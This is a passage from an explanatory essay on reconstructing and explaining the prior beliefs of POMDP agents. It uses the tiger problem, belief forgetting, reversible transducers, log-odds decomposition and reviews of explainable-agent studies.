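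*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) names noisy observations as another source of forgetting. Noise alone can't be enough, since an agent that gets no useful observations of an unchanging world keeps its initial belief forever. Noise helps when the world also changes, because a noisy observation can't increase the difference between two beliefs by much.

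Golowich and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach, requiring informative observations and assuming nothing about how the world moves. Their condition is called γ-observability. For any two beliefs b and b′, the observations they predict must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do:

Σₒ |Pr(o | b) − Pr(o | b′)| ≥ γ × Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

For a tiger agent with 85% hearing, γ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. With 65% hearing it is 0.3, and with useless hearing it is zero.

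The theorem compares an agent that has the correct belief with another that starts t steps before the present by giving all S states equal probability. Both then see the same actions and observations. If γ-observability holds and

t ≥ C × γ⁻⁴ × log(S ÷ ε)

then the sum of the absolute differences between their present beliefs is at most ε on average. Here ε is the chosen margin of error, C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem, and the average covers the histories that the world would really produce. Because t depends on the logarithm of ε, each further decimal place of agreement takes the same number of extra steps. This is what it means for the initial difference to fade exponentially.

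The proof relies on the fact that agents who disagree about the state predict different observations. On average, each observation reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct and incorrect beliefs by the divergence between their predictions, and transitions never increase it. This argument alone gives a slower rate, so Golowich and colleagues use another measure of distance to prove the exponential rate. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the result for a wide range of starting beliefs besides the uniform one. The range can't include every belief, because an agent that has ruled out the true state will never correct its mistake if the state doesn't change.

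The theorem shows how forgetting depends on γ and ε, but an analyst can't use it to work out how many steps forgetting takes in a particular case. The proof guarantees that its measure of distance shrinks by at least a fraction γ⁴ ÷ 2⁴⁰ per step, which is about one part in 4.6 trillion for the tiger agent. The distance actually shrinks far faster, and the analyst can find the real rate by running the update from several starting beliefs, as in the table above.

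Forgetting makes an initial belief impossible to recover in practice, because initial beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 lead to posteriors that differ by too little to measure. The initial belief also no longer explains the present one. After five noises on the left, both agents in the switching world are about 98% sure of "left", and this confidence comes from the noises and the agents' model of the world.

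If part of the world never changes and no observation bears on it, the agent's initial belief about that part stays the same. An analyst can then read the initial belief directly from the posterior, and it fully explains what the agent now believes about that part.

These results compare agents that receive the same observations and take the same actions, as *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) makes explicit. But agents with different initial beliefs may act differently. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts with a belief of 0.97 opens a door at once, while one that starts at 0.5 listens. An initial belief can therefore still explain why an agent has the evidence it does, even after its direct effect on the agent's beliefs has disappeared.

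### Running a world backwards

Someone who tests an AI agent in a simulation may want to run the simulation backwards from a bad outcome. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, work out when this is possible. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds a brain signals that the brain can't distinguish from real ones. More broadly, they look for simpler simulations that an agent can't distinguish from more detailed ones.

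An agent influences its world only through actions and learns about it only through outcomes, such as observations and rewards. Rosas and colleagues define a world model as a sequence of hidden states that links actions to outcomes and follows two rules. The present state and action must determine the probabilities of the present outcome, regardless of earlier history, and future actions must not affect past states. A transducer is a world model with an initial distribution over states, in which the present state, action and outcome determine the probabilities of the next state, again regardless of earlier history. A POMDP is one kind of transducer.

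Their example is a robot with a deck of cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. One transducer tracks the order of the deck. Another tracks how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which is enough to predict colours during the first pass through the deck. This second transducer describes what the robot knows rather than the order of the cards.

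A transducer is reversible if it has a second set of probabilities that leads from each later state and action to the earlier state and outcome, and that reproduces the same histories with the same probabilities. Rosas and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when

Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, all actions) = Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

Once we know the next state and the action that led to it, the other actions give no further information about the earlier state.

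Most transducers fail this test because earlier actions usually affect which earlier states were likely. Suppose the deck starts in a known order, and the robot moves a few cards to the bottom and then shuffles. An analyst can work out the order just before the shuffle by counting the moves, but the shuffled deck contains no record of that count. If the robot could only move cards from top to bottom or from bottom to top, each order would have a single predecessor for each action and the transducer would be reversible. Worlds that have no memory or ignore the agent's actions are also reversible.

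A log of actions removes this restriction. Rosas and colleagues show that an analyst can run any transducer backwards by using the whole sequence of actions at each step. The calculation still requires the initial distribution over states, so the analyst must supply a reference prior if the simulation doesn't specify that distribution.

### Retrodictive beliefs

An analyst can ask what state the world started in even when the transducer is not reversible. Rosas and colleagues define the retrodictive belief as the probability of each initial state given every action and outcome since. This is the smoothed belief about the initial state.

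The retrodictive belief can be calculated from a table with the probability of every combination of initial and present state. Each new action and outcome updates the present states and rescales the table, while the initial states keep their labels. Summing over the initial states gives the current belief, and summing over the present states gives the retrodictive belief.

Suppose the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 before each noise, and that an agent starts at 0.5 and hears two noises on the left. The table is then:

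| | Tiger now on the left | Tiger now on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left at the start | 0.843 | 0.019 | 0.862 |
| Tiger on the right at the start | 0.110 | 0.028 | 0.138 |
| Total | 0.953 | 0.047 | 1 |

The current belief in "left" is 0.953. The retrodictive belief is 0.862, up from 0.78 after the first noise. Further noises on the left would raise it only to about 0.88, because the more often the tiger may have moved, the less a new noise reveals about where it began.

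Rosas and colleagues contrast this "reverse interpretability" with the usual study of what an agent can predict. They suggest that an analyst could start from an undesirable outcome and look for tipping points, for "danger zones" that tend to lead to such outcomes, and for the origins of an agent's patterns of behaviour. The method requires no assumptions about the agent's internal workings. However, the paper is theoretical and doesn't test these uses on an agent. A state that often precedes a bad outcome may not have caused it. To check whether it did, the analyst would have to rerun the simulation with that state changed.

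Like any smoothed belief, a retrodictive belief is about the world's past state. It doesn't show what the agent under study believed. In the example, the agent's starting belief was 0.5. The definition of a world model allows the model's states to be an agent's beliefs, and reversing such a model would be a way to study earlier beliefs. But the retrodictive analysis of a simulated environment is about the states of that environment.

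An investigator may want to infer both what happened and what the agent believed. Suppose the agent in the example opens the right-hand door after the two noises and finds the tiger. Retrodiction from this outcome gives a 55% chance that the tiger was on the right all along and both noises were misleading, and a 35% chance that it started on the left and moved just before the second noise. These figures would help the investigator decide whether to improve the agent's hearing or keep the tiger still. The investigator would need the agent's beliefs to decide whether it was careless or prejudiced. The agent initially thought both sides equally likely and was 95% sure the tiger was on the left when it opened the door, so its choice was reasonable on its own evidence.

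### How far back to go, and what to record

Before reversing a long history, an analyst can check how much of the initial belief is left to recover by running the recorded actions and observations forwards from certainty in each possible state and comparing the results. After ten uninformative steps in the switching world, the results differ by 0.107, and a posterior rounded to two decimal places gives the initial belief to within 0.05. After twenty steps, they differ by 0.012, and the same rounding gives the initial belief only to within 0.43. Going back that far is pointless unless the posterior is known much more precisely.

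An analyst who only wants to explain the present belief can stop going back at the point where different starting beliefs lead to nearly the same one. The agent's beliefs before that point affect its present belief only through later actions and evidence.

An agent's designer can avoid most of this work by saving the agent's belief at checkpoints. Checkpoints are most valuable just before an event that destroys information, such as opening a door in the tiger problem or clearing the agent's memory. They are also useful just before an action with serious consequences, since investigators are most likely to ask about the belief behind such an action. If nobody logs the observations, the checkpoints should also be close together, so that few candidate histories fit between them.

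An analyst who has a complete log of the agent's actions and observations largely doesn't need to reverse its updates. They can start from a checkpoint and repeat the updates forwards, which gives every later belief. Without a checkpoint, they can replay the log from several very different starting beliefs. Once the results agree, the analyst knows what the agent believed from then on, and only the earlier beliefs remain uncertain. The log has to contain what the agent received, which may differ from what was true or what its designers meant to show it.

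Replaying a log forwards still requires the agent's model, but mistakes in the model do less damage than when inferring backwards. In simulations, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds that with a slightly wrong model, the error in the belief rises at first and then levels off. This plateau is higher when the model is worse or the filter forgets more slowly.

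Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.9 and assumes the world switches state with probability 0.1 at each step. After ten uninformative observations, its belief is 0.543. An analyst who wrongly assumes a switching probability of 0.12 and replays the log from 0.9 gets 0.526, an error of less than 0.02. Working backwards from 0.543 with the same wrong probability gives an initial belief of 1.17, which is not a valid probability.

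A second checkpoint later in the log lets the analyst test the replay. If the replayed belief differs from the stored one by more than rounding can explain, either the analyst has the wrong model or the agent didn't update as assumed. The analyst can then look for the cause between the two checkpoints.

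## What a reconstructed prior explains

Once an analyst has an agent's earlier belief, from a checkpoint or by running an update backwards, they can use it to explain why the agent holds its current belief. The explanation separates what the agent already believed from what it learned in the situation. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) makes the same division when it traces an agent's attitude toward uncertainty to its prior beliefs and the total evidence that constrains them.

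### Dividing a belief

On the log-odds scale, Bayes' rule divides a belief by simple addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio

In the tiger problem, a noise on the left adds 1.73 to the agent's log-odds on "left", and a noise on the right subtracts 1.73. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. One left noise raises its log-odds to 1.73, a belief of 0.85, and all 1.73 comes from the noise.

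Dividing the probability itself is misleading. Two left noises take a belief from 0.5 to 0.85 and then to 0.97, so the earlier noise seems to contribute 35 percentage points and the later one only 12. But the two noises are equally informative, and each adds the same amount to the log-odds.

With more than two states, the analyst should compare them in pairs, using the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The prior may explain the agent's preference in one pair, while the evidence explains it in another. For example, an agent might look behind the third of three doors, see no tiger, and then assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to the tiger being behind doors one, two and three. Seeing no tiger there was equally probable whether the tiger was behind door one or door two, so it left the ratio between them unchanged, and the agent must already have favoured door one by three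 to two. The agent favours door one over door three because the look ruled out door three, and it would do so whatever the prior odds, as long as it had not already ruled out door one.

If the state may have changed before the observation, the sum has a third term. In the noisy game of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, an agent with a belief of 0.85 that hears another left noise moves to 0.95. Its new log-odds are the sum of 1.73 from the prior, −0.47 for the chance that the tiger has moved, and 1.73 from the noise. The middle term depends on the prior as well as on the world. For an agent at 0.97, the same chance of movement would reduce the log-odds by 1.52, because a more confident belief weakens more when the information behind it may be out of date.

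### Same belief, same action, opposite reasons

Suppose a keeper tells one agent that the tiger is on the left, and the agent trusts the keeper enough to arrive 97% sure. Another agent gets no briefing and arrives 50% sure. Each agent must listen once and then has one more action. The unbriefed agent hears a noise on the left, the briefed agent hears one on the right, and both end up 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. An agent with one action left should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Both agents therefore listen again, which at this point only means leaving the doors shut.

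The briefing shifted the briefed agent's log-odds toward left as much as two left noises would. That agent then heard one right noise, so it leans left despite the evidence. The unbriefed agent reached the same log-odds by starting from an even prior and hearing one left noise, so its lean comes entirely from the evidence. Percentages would describe the briefed agent's belief badly, since its prior supplied 200% of the final log-odds and the evidence supplied −100%.

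To explain the actions, the analyst can work out what each agent would have done with the other prior or the other noise:

| | Hears a noise on the left | Hears a noise on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at 0.5 | Ends at 0.85 and listens | Ends at 0.15 and listens |
| Arrives at 0.97 | Ends at 0.99 and opens the right-hand door | Ends at 0.85 and listens |

The unbriefed agent was cautious because it started without an opinion, not because of the noise. It would have listened whatever it heard, but an agent that started with a prior of 0.97 and heard the same noise would have opened the door. The briefed agent was cautious because of the noise. It would have opened the door if the noise had come from the left. Given the noise it did hear, it would have acted the same way with a prior of 0.5.

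So the unbriefed agent got its belief from the noise and its caution from its prior, and these roles were reversed for the briefed agent. Knowing this helps a designer decide what to fix. If the tiger turns out to be on the right, the unbriefed agent was misled by its hearing, but the briefed agent was misled by its keeper, so better hearing would do little to help it.

### Testing the account

It is easy to make up a history that ends at 0.85, so an account of the agent's prior explains its belief only when it also predicts what the agent would believe given other evidence. If the last noise had been the opposite one, the unbriefed agent would now be at 0.15 and the briefed agent at 0.99. An analyst who confuses the two histories will get this prediction badly wrong.

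New evidence can't replace this test. Another left noise would take both agents to 0.97, and a right noise would take both to 0.5, because a belief contains everything in the history that affects future updates. The analyst has to change evidence that the agent has already used. With a software agent, they can rerun the game from the start with a different noise. With an animal or a person, they may have to test another individual that probably shares the prior, or the same individual on another occasion when it starts afresh.

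Some agents can also discard evidence after updating on it. If the analyst tells them that the last noise was a recording, the unbriefed agent should return to 0.5 and the briefed agent to 0.97. To do this, the agent must remember what it heard, because an agent that stores only its current belief can't tell which noise to remove. A language model with the whole exchange in its prompt has this record, but may not use it correctly.

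An account can pass the test and still be wrong. Agents that start at 0.5 and 0.7 can have the same posterior after each noise if they make different assumptions about their hearing, so swapping one noise for another won't distinguish them. Leaving out the noise would distinguish them, because their beliefs would then be 0.5 and 0.7.

### Explanations that start from the present belief

Most researchers who work on explaining POMDP agents try to explain the agent's actions and take its belief as given. Several of their studies tested explanations on people, but none used reconstructed priors, so the case for reconstructed priors as explanations rests on argument and has not been tested on people.

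In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill had a simulated robot explain itself by filling in sentence templates from its own POMDP. One template gives the robot's current belief ("I am 67% confident about this assessment"). Others give its observations, how often its sensors fail, the likely outcomes and the expected rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among four works that explain an action by both the features behind it and its expected results.

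In the experiment, a person and the robot searched eight buildings in each of three missions. The robot scanned each building and called it safe or dangerous, and the person decided whether to spend about 30 seconds putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear meant starting again. Half of the eight versions of the robot were always right. The others had a faulty camera that missed gunmen. In addition to its verdict, the robot gave no explanation, the readings of two sensors, the readings of three sensors, or its confidence. The results for the faulty robot were:

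| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Feeling of understanding it (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Missions completed | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Correct decisions about the gear | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |

The two-sensor explanation covered the chemical sensor and the camera. Someone who distrusted the camera still couldn't tell whether gunmen were inside. The third sensor, a microphone, could pick up a suspicious conversation, so people could act on what the robot told them. When the robot was always right, no explanation made a significant difference.

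These effects are large, but the study's design makes them less certain than they appear. Wang and colleagues added the two successful explanations in a later round, after the two-sensor version had failed, so the groups in the comparison were not all recruited together. They also excluded 18 of 220 participants for incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports the same averages for the conditions the two papers share, so it appears to describe the same participants and should not count as a replication.

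Across the 140 people in that analysis, the feeling of understanding the robot's decisions correlated at 0.71 with trust but at only 0.18 with completing missions. Wang and colleagues found it worrying that people who were told only the robot's confidence also felt they understood its decisions, although they had no way to learn that the camera was at fault.

A confidence statement gives the robot's posterior and a sensor reading gives an observation, but none of the templates gives its prior, the belief it held before it scanned the building. A robot that is 78% sure a café is dangerous may have detected something, or it may have expected danger before it arrived. Its teammate might want to know which, particularly if the robot expects every café to be dangerous. Another experiment would have to test whether people make better decisions with this information.

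Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, let the user ask why the agent did not do something else. A robot searches a grid for a missing person while its battery runs down. The user draws another route, and the program compares what that route and the robot's policy would achieve on average over everywhere the person might be. In one case, finding the person is worth 500 and visiting a particular square is worth 3. With later successes counting for less, the results are:

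| | Finding the person | Visiting the square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.731 | 0.036 | about 366 |
| User's route | 0.296 | 0.684 | about 150 |

In the run that prompted the question, the user's route would have earned 334 against the robot's 270, because the person happened to be in a corner that the route reached sooner. The user drew the route after learning where the person was, whereas the robot started out treating every square as equally likely. A robot that had been sure of the corner could have gone straight there, so the initial belief explains much of the difference. Kraske and colleagues know that belief because they chose it, but an analyst studying an agent built by someone else would have to reconstruct it before making the comparison.

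The comparison also favours the robot, because its policy responds to new observations while the user's route is fixed. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that a real user would probably change course on seeing something new. They present two case studies and no tests with users.

In *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information*, Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) explain an action by what the agent did not know. They place the agent in a copy of its world where it can see some hidden feature perfectly for a few steps, then return it to the original world. The value of information is how much the agent's expected reward rises. The influence of information is how much the knowledge would change the probability of the agent's action. For example, an agent that was waiting to learn something will usually stop waiting once it knows.

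The value of knowing one feature can depend on which others the agent knows. A driver may gain nothing from learning that one lane is clear until they know about the other. Mahmud and colleagues therefore use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward. They reveal the features in every possible order, record how much value each one adds, and average those amounts for each feature. The averages add up to the value of knowing all the features. Dividing a belief into prior and evidence needs no averaging when the state has not changed, because each contributes the same amount in log-odds in either order.

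Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on four simulated driving problems with 12 to 36 states each. The features with the highest value of information also tended to have the most influence on what the car did, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.89. They also installed the method in a real car. When a traffic light turned green and the car didn't move, a question mark appeared over the light on the developers' screen, because the car's belief about the colour was still uncertain. This could help an engineer find a fault, but they leave user studies to future work.

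Knowing where the tiger is would be worth the same to both tiger agents at 0.85. Each could open the correct door for 10 instead of listening for −1, a gain of 11. Any method that looks forward from the present belief will explain both agents the same way. It correctly explains that they listened because they were not sure enough, but it can't explain why they were not sure.

### What makes an explanation good

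More recent work offers better tests than asking people whether they feel they understand. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a map on which a team of agents had failed at a task, read an explanation, and then predicted what would happen on another map. The study's explanations led to more correct answers than a baseline did. An experiment on reconstructed priors could take the same form. Participants would learn that an agent's belief is 0.85 and then predict what it would be if the last noise had been the opposite one. Those who also learned the prior should do much better, because without it the answer could be 0.15 or 0.99.

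People also seem to prefer explanations that identify what made a difference. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, showed 41 people animations of a player looking for keys hidden in boxes. For each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to say them. A model then scored the statements for accuracy, informativity and causal relevance. Accuracy was the probability that the player really held the belief. Informativity was how much the statement would tell a listener who could see the scene. Causal relevance depended on whether the player would still have acted that way if the belief had been different.

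Causal relevance correlated with people's rankings at 0.81, informativity at 0.43 and accuracy at 0.36. Combining all three gave 0.82, barely an improvement on causal relevance alone. If the player walks to box 1, people would rather say "she thinks there's a blue key in box 1" than "she believes box 2 is empty", even when the second statement is almost certainly true. Ying and colleagues chose statements that were all plausible, so accuracy could make little difference, and they fitted the model's weights to the same rankings they tested it against. The experiment also covers only beliefs at the time of acting, not where they came from. Still, it supports citing the unbriefed agent's prior when explaining its caution and leaving out the noise, which didn't affect what it did.

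A language model can do some of this work by querying a simulator. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) let a language model query what a vehicle was doing in a driving simulator, add or remove a vehicle, or change one manoeuvre, and then write an explanation from the results. Across ten driving scenarios and five language models, this raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7%. For four of the models, it also raised a reader's accuracy in predicting a vehicle's goal by 23%. The reader was another language model, so these figures don't show that people would benefit. None of the available queries changes what a vehicle believed beforehand, but one could be added wherever the simulator stores beliefs.

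*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that observes the first half of an agent's path, infers which of 24 places the agent thinks are open, and predicts where it is going. When the researchers edited the inferred belief so that the agent's actual goal was marked closed, the predictions shifted in the expected direction. The effect was most robust for agents the system had not seen in training. This shows that the system uses the inferred belief, but not whether the agent held it, because the edit changes only the system's representation of the agent.

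What to tell someone also depends on what they already know. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) accounts for this by having the agent model how an observer infers its policy, then highlight the parts of a scene that would make the observer give the most weight to the agent's actual policy. By the same reasoning, a listener who heard the tiger's noise needs to know the agent's prior, and one who knows about the briefing needs to know what the agent heard.

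### Objections

As Chattopadhayay and Halder explain, a POMDP can be rewritten as a fully observable problem whose states are the agent's beliefs, and the best action then depends only on the current belief. A reconstructed prior therefore can't improve predictions of what the agent will do next if its current belief, model and policy are known. But people also ask why the agent holds that belief, what it would have done on other evidence, and what to change so that it does better next time. The rewritten problem takes the belief as its starting point, so it can't be used to answer these questions. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, includes the agent's history among the things an explanation of its decisions may need to cover.

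A log of the agent's beliefs would show its real history, so an analyst who has one should use it instead of reconstructing the prior. But a log records what the agent believed at each step without showing which steps mattered. The briefed agent's log would contain 0.97, a noise on the right, and 0.85. The analyst would still have to divide the final belief between the briefing and the noise, and work out what the agent would have done otherwise, to find that the noise made it listen and the briefing did not. Reconstruction is for agents with no such log, including people, animals, and language models whose beliefs nobody recorded.

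A harder objection to answer is that a prior can fit perfectly even if the agent never held it. The inflation forecasters, for example, probably never performed the update that the study reversed. An analyst can reduce the problem by claiming only what is true of every consistent prior. For the agent that looked behind the third door, every consistent prior favours door one over door two by three to two. If the update rule is right, the analyst can safely claim that ratio, but not how surprised the agent was to find no tiger, because the consistent priors give the third door different probabilities.

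If the agent never updated in the assumed way, the whole set of consistent priors is wrong, and only a failed prediction or an independent look at the agent will show it. An analyst who can't defend the update rule can still use reverse-Bayes analysis to make a weaker claim about what the agent would have had to believe beforehand to justify its conclusion.

Finally, a prior is itself a belief, so it needs explaining too. If an agent is sure of something because it was already sure, the analyst still has to explain why it was sure before. Sometimes an earlier update explains this. The briefed agent's prior came from what the keeper told it, which is evidence like any other. Eventually the analyst reaches the initial belief, which must be explained by something other than the agent's own updates, such as its designer's choices, its training or its evolution.

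It is reasonable to end an explanation at a prior if the prior explains more than it assumes. A prior reconstructed from one posterior only replaces one number with another, and when the tiger does not move, every posterior has some prior that fits it. But if the same prior also predicts the agent's belief after a noise from the right, after two noises from the left, and after no noise, then one number accounts for four beliefs. The analyst has then learned something about the agent, even without knowing where the prior came from.

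### What it did believe and what it would have believed

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised the problem of old evidence. By 1915 astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein showed that year that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists generally treat this as strong evidence for the theory. But anyone already certain of a fact gives it a probability of one, so conditioning on it changes no probabilities, and by Bayes' rule the old fact would not support the new theory.

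Colin Howson, another philosopher, answered that we should measure the support against what the person would have believed if they had not known the fact. Explaining an agent's belief requires the same approach. Once the tiger agent has heard a noise, it is certain of having heard it, so under its current probabilities the noise would add no support for its belief. The log likelihood ratio of 1.73 measures that support correctly because it uses how probable the noise was in each state before the agent heard it.

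Howson's answer involves a belief that the agent may never have held. This makes no difference for the unbriefed agent, which believed 0.5 before the noise and would still believe 0.5 now if there had been no noise. But in the game where the tiger can move, an agent that was at 0.85 before the last growl would now be at 0.78 without it, because the tiger has had time to move. Reversing the whole update gives the 0.85 that the agent did believe, while reversing only the observation gives the 0.78 that it would have believed.

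The gap is wider for evidence from the middle of a history. An agent that starts at 0.5 and hears left, right, left goes to 0.85, back to 0.5, and up to 0.85 again. Without the right noise it would now be at 0.97, a belief it never held. The analyst can use a checkpoint to confirm what the agent did believe, but has to rerun the agent to confirm the 0.97. The analyst also has to decide whether the agent's actions stay the same in the rerun. For example, if the analyst replaces the right noise with a left one, an agent playing the indefinite version of the game will open a door after two left noises and never hear the third.

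It is often unclear what a person would have believed without some fact, since they would have had different thoughts and might never have considered the theory. This is easier to work out for a POMDP agent with a known model, because the analyst can leave out one observation and repeat the calculation. For a language model, the difficulty depends on how it got the fact. If the fact was in the prompt, the analyst can remove it and ask again. If the model learned the fact in training, it may never have held a belief about the question without knowing the fact. Someone would have to train another model without the fact, and that model might differ in other ways too.

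### Reporting a reconstructed prior

A reader can't judge a bare statement that "the agent's prior was 0.5". The report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the reversal, and should commit to a prediction. For example, suppose a language model states a belief of 0.70 after a left noise. From similar questions with known priors, the analyst estimates that it gives evidence between 0.4 and 0.6 of its proper weight. The report might then contain:

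| What to report | In this example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, where they came from, and their likely errors | A stated belief of 0.70, rounded to two decimals; one left noise, which the analyst put in the prompt; a tiger that can't move |
| Update rule and the agent's assumed model | Full weight on the prior and 0.4 to 0.6 on the evidence; hearing that is 85% accurate |
| Every consistent prior | 0.45 to 0.54, with rounding adding less than 0.01 at either end |
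| Rule for choosing one prior, with any reference prior | None, since the whole range supports the same explanation |
| A prediction that could refute the account | With a right noise in place of the left one, a belief between 0.23 and 0.37 |

The explanation is that the model had almost no opinion beforehand and learned most of what it believes from the noise. The analyst should write down the prediction before asking again with the other noise, and ask in a fresh conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second.

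The explanation is also easier to test when the predicted range is narrow. If the weight on evidence could be anything from 0 to 1, the predicted belief could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.70. Almost any plausible answer would then fit, and the analyst could not tell whether the model began with an opinion. With the narrower range, an answer of 0.07 would refute the explanation. It would suggest that the model gives the evidence its full weight and started at 0.29, leaning towards the right-hand door before it received any evidence.
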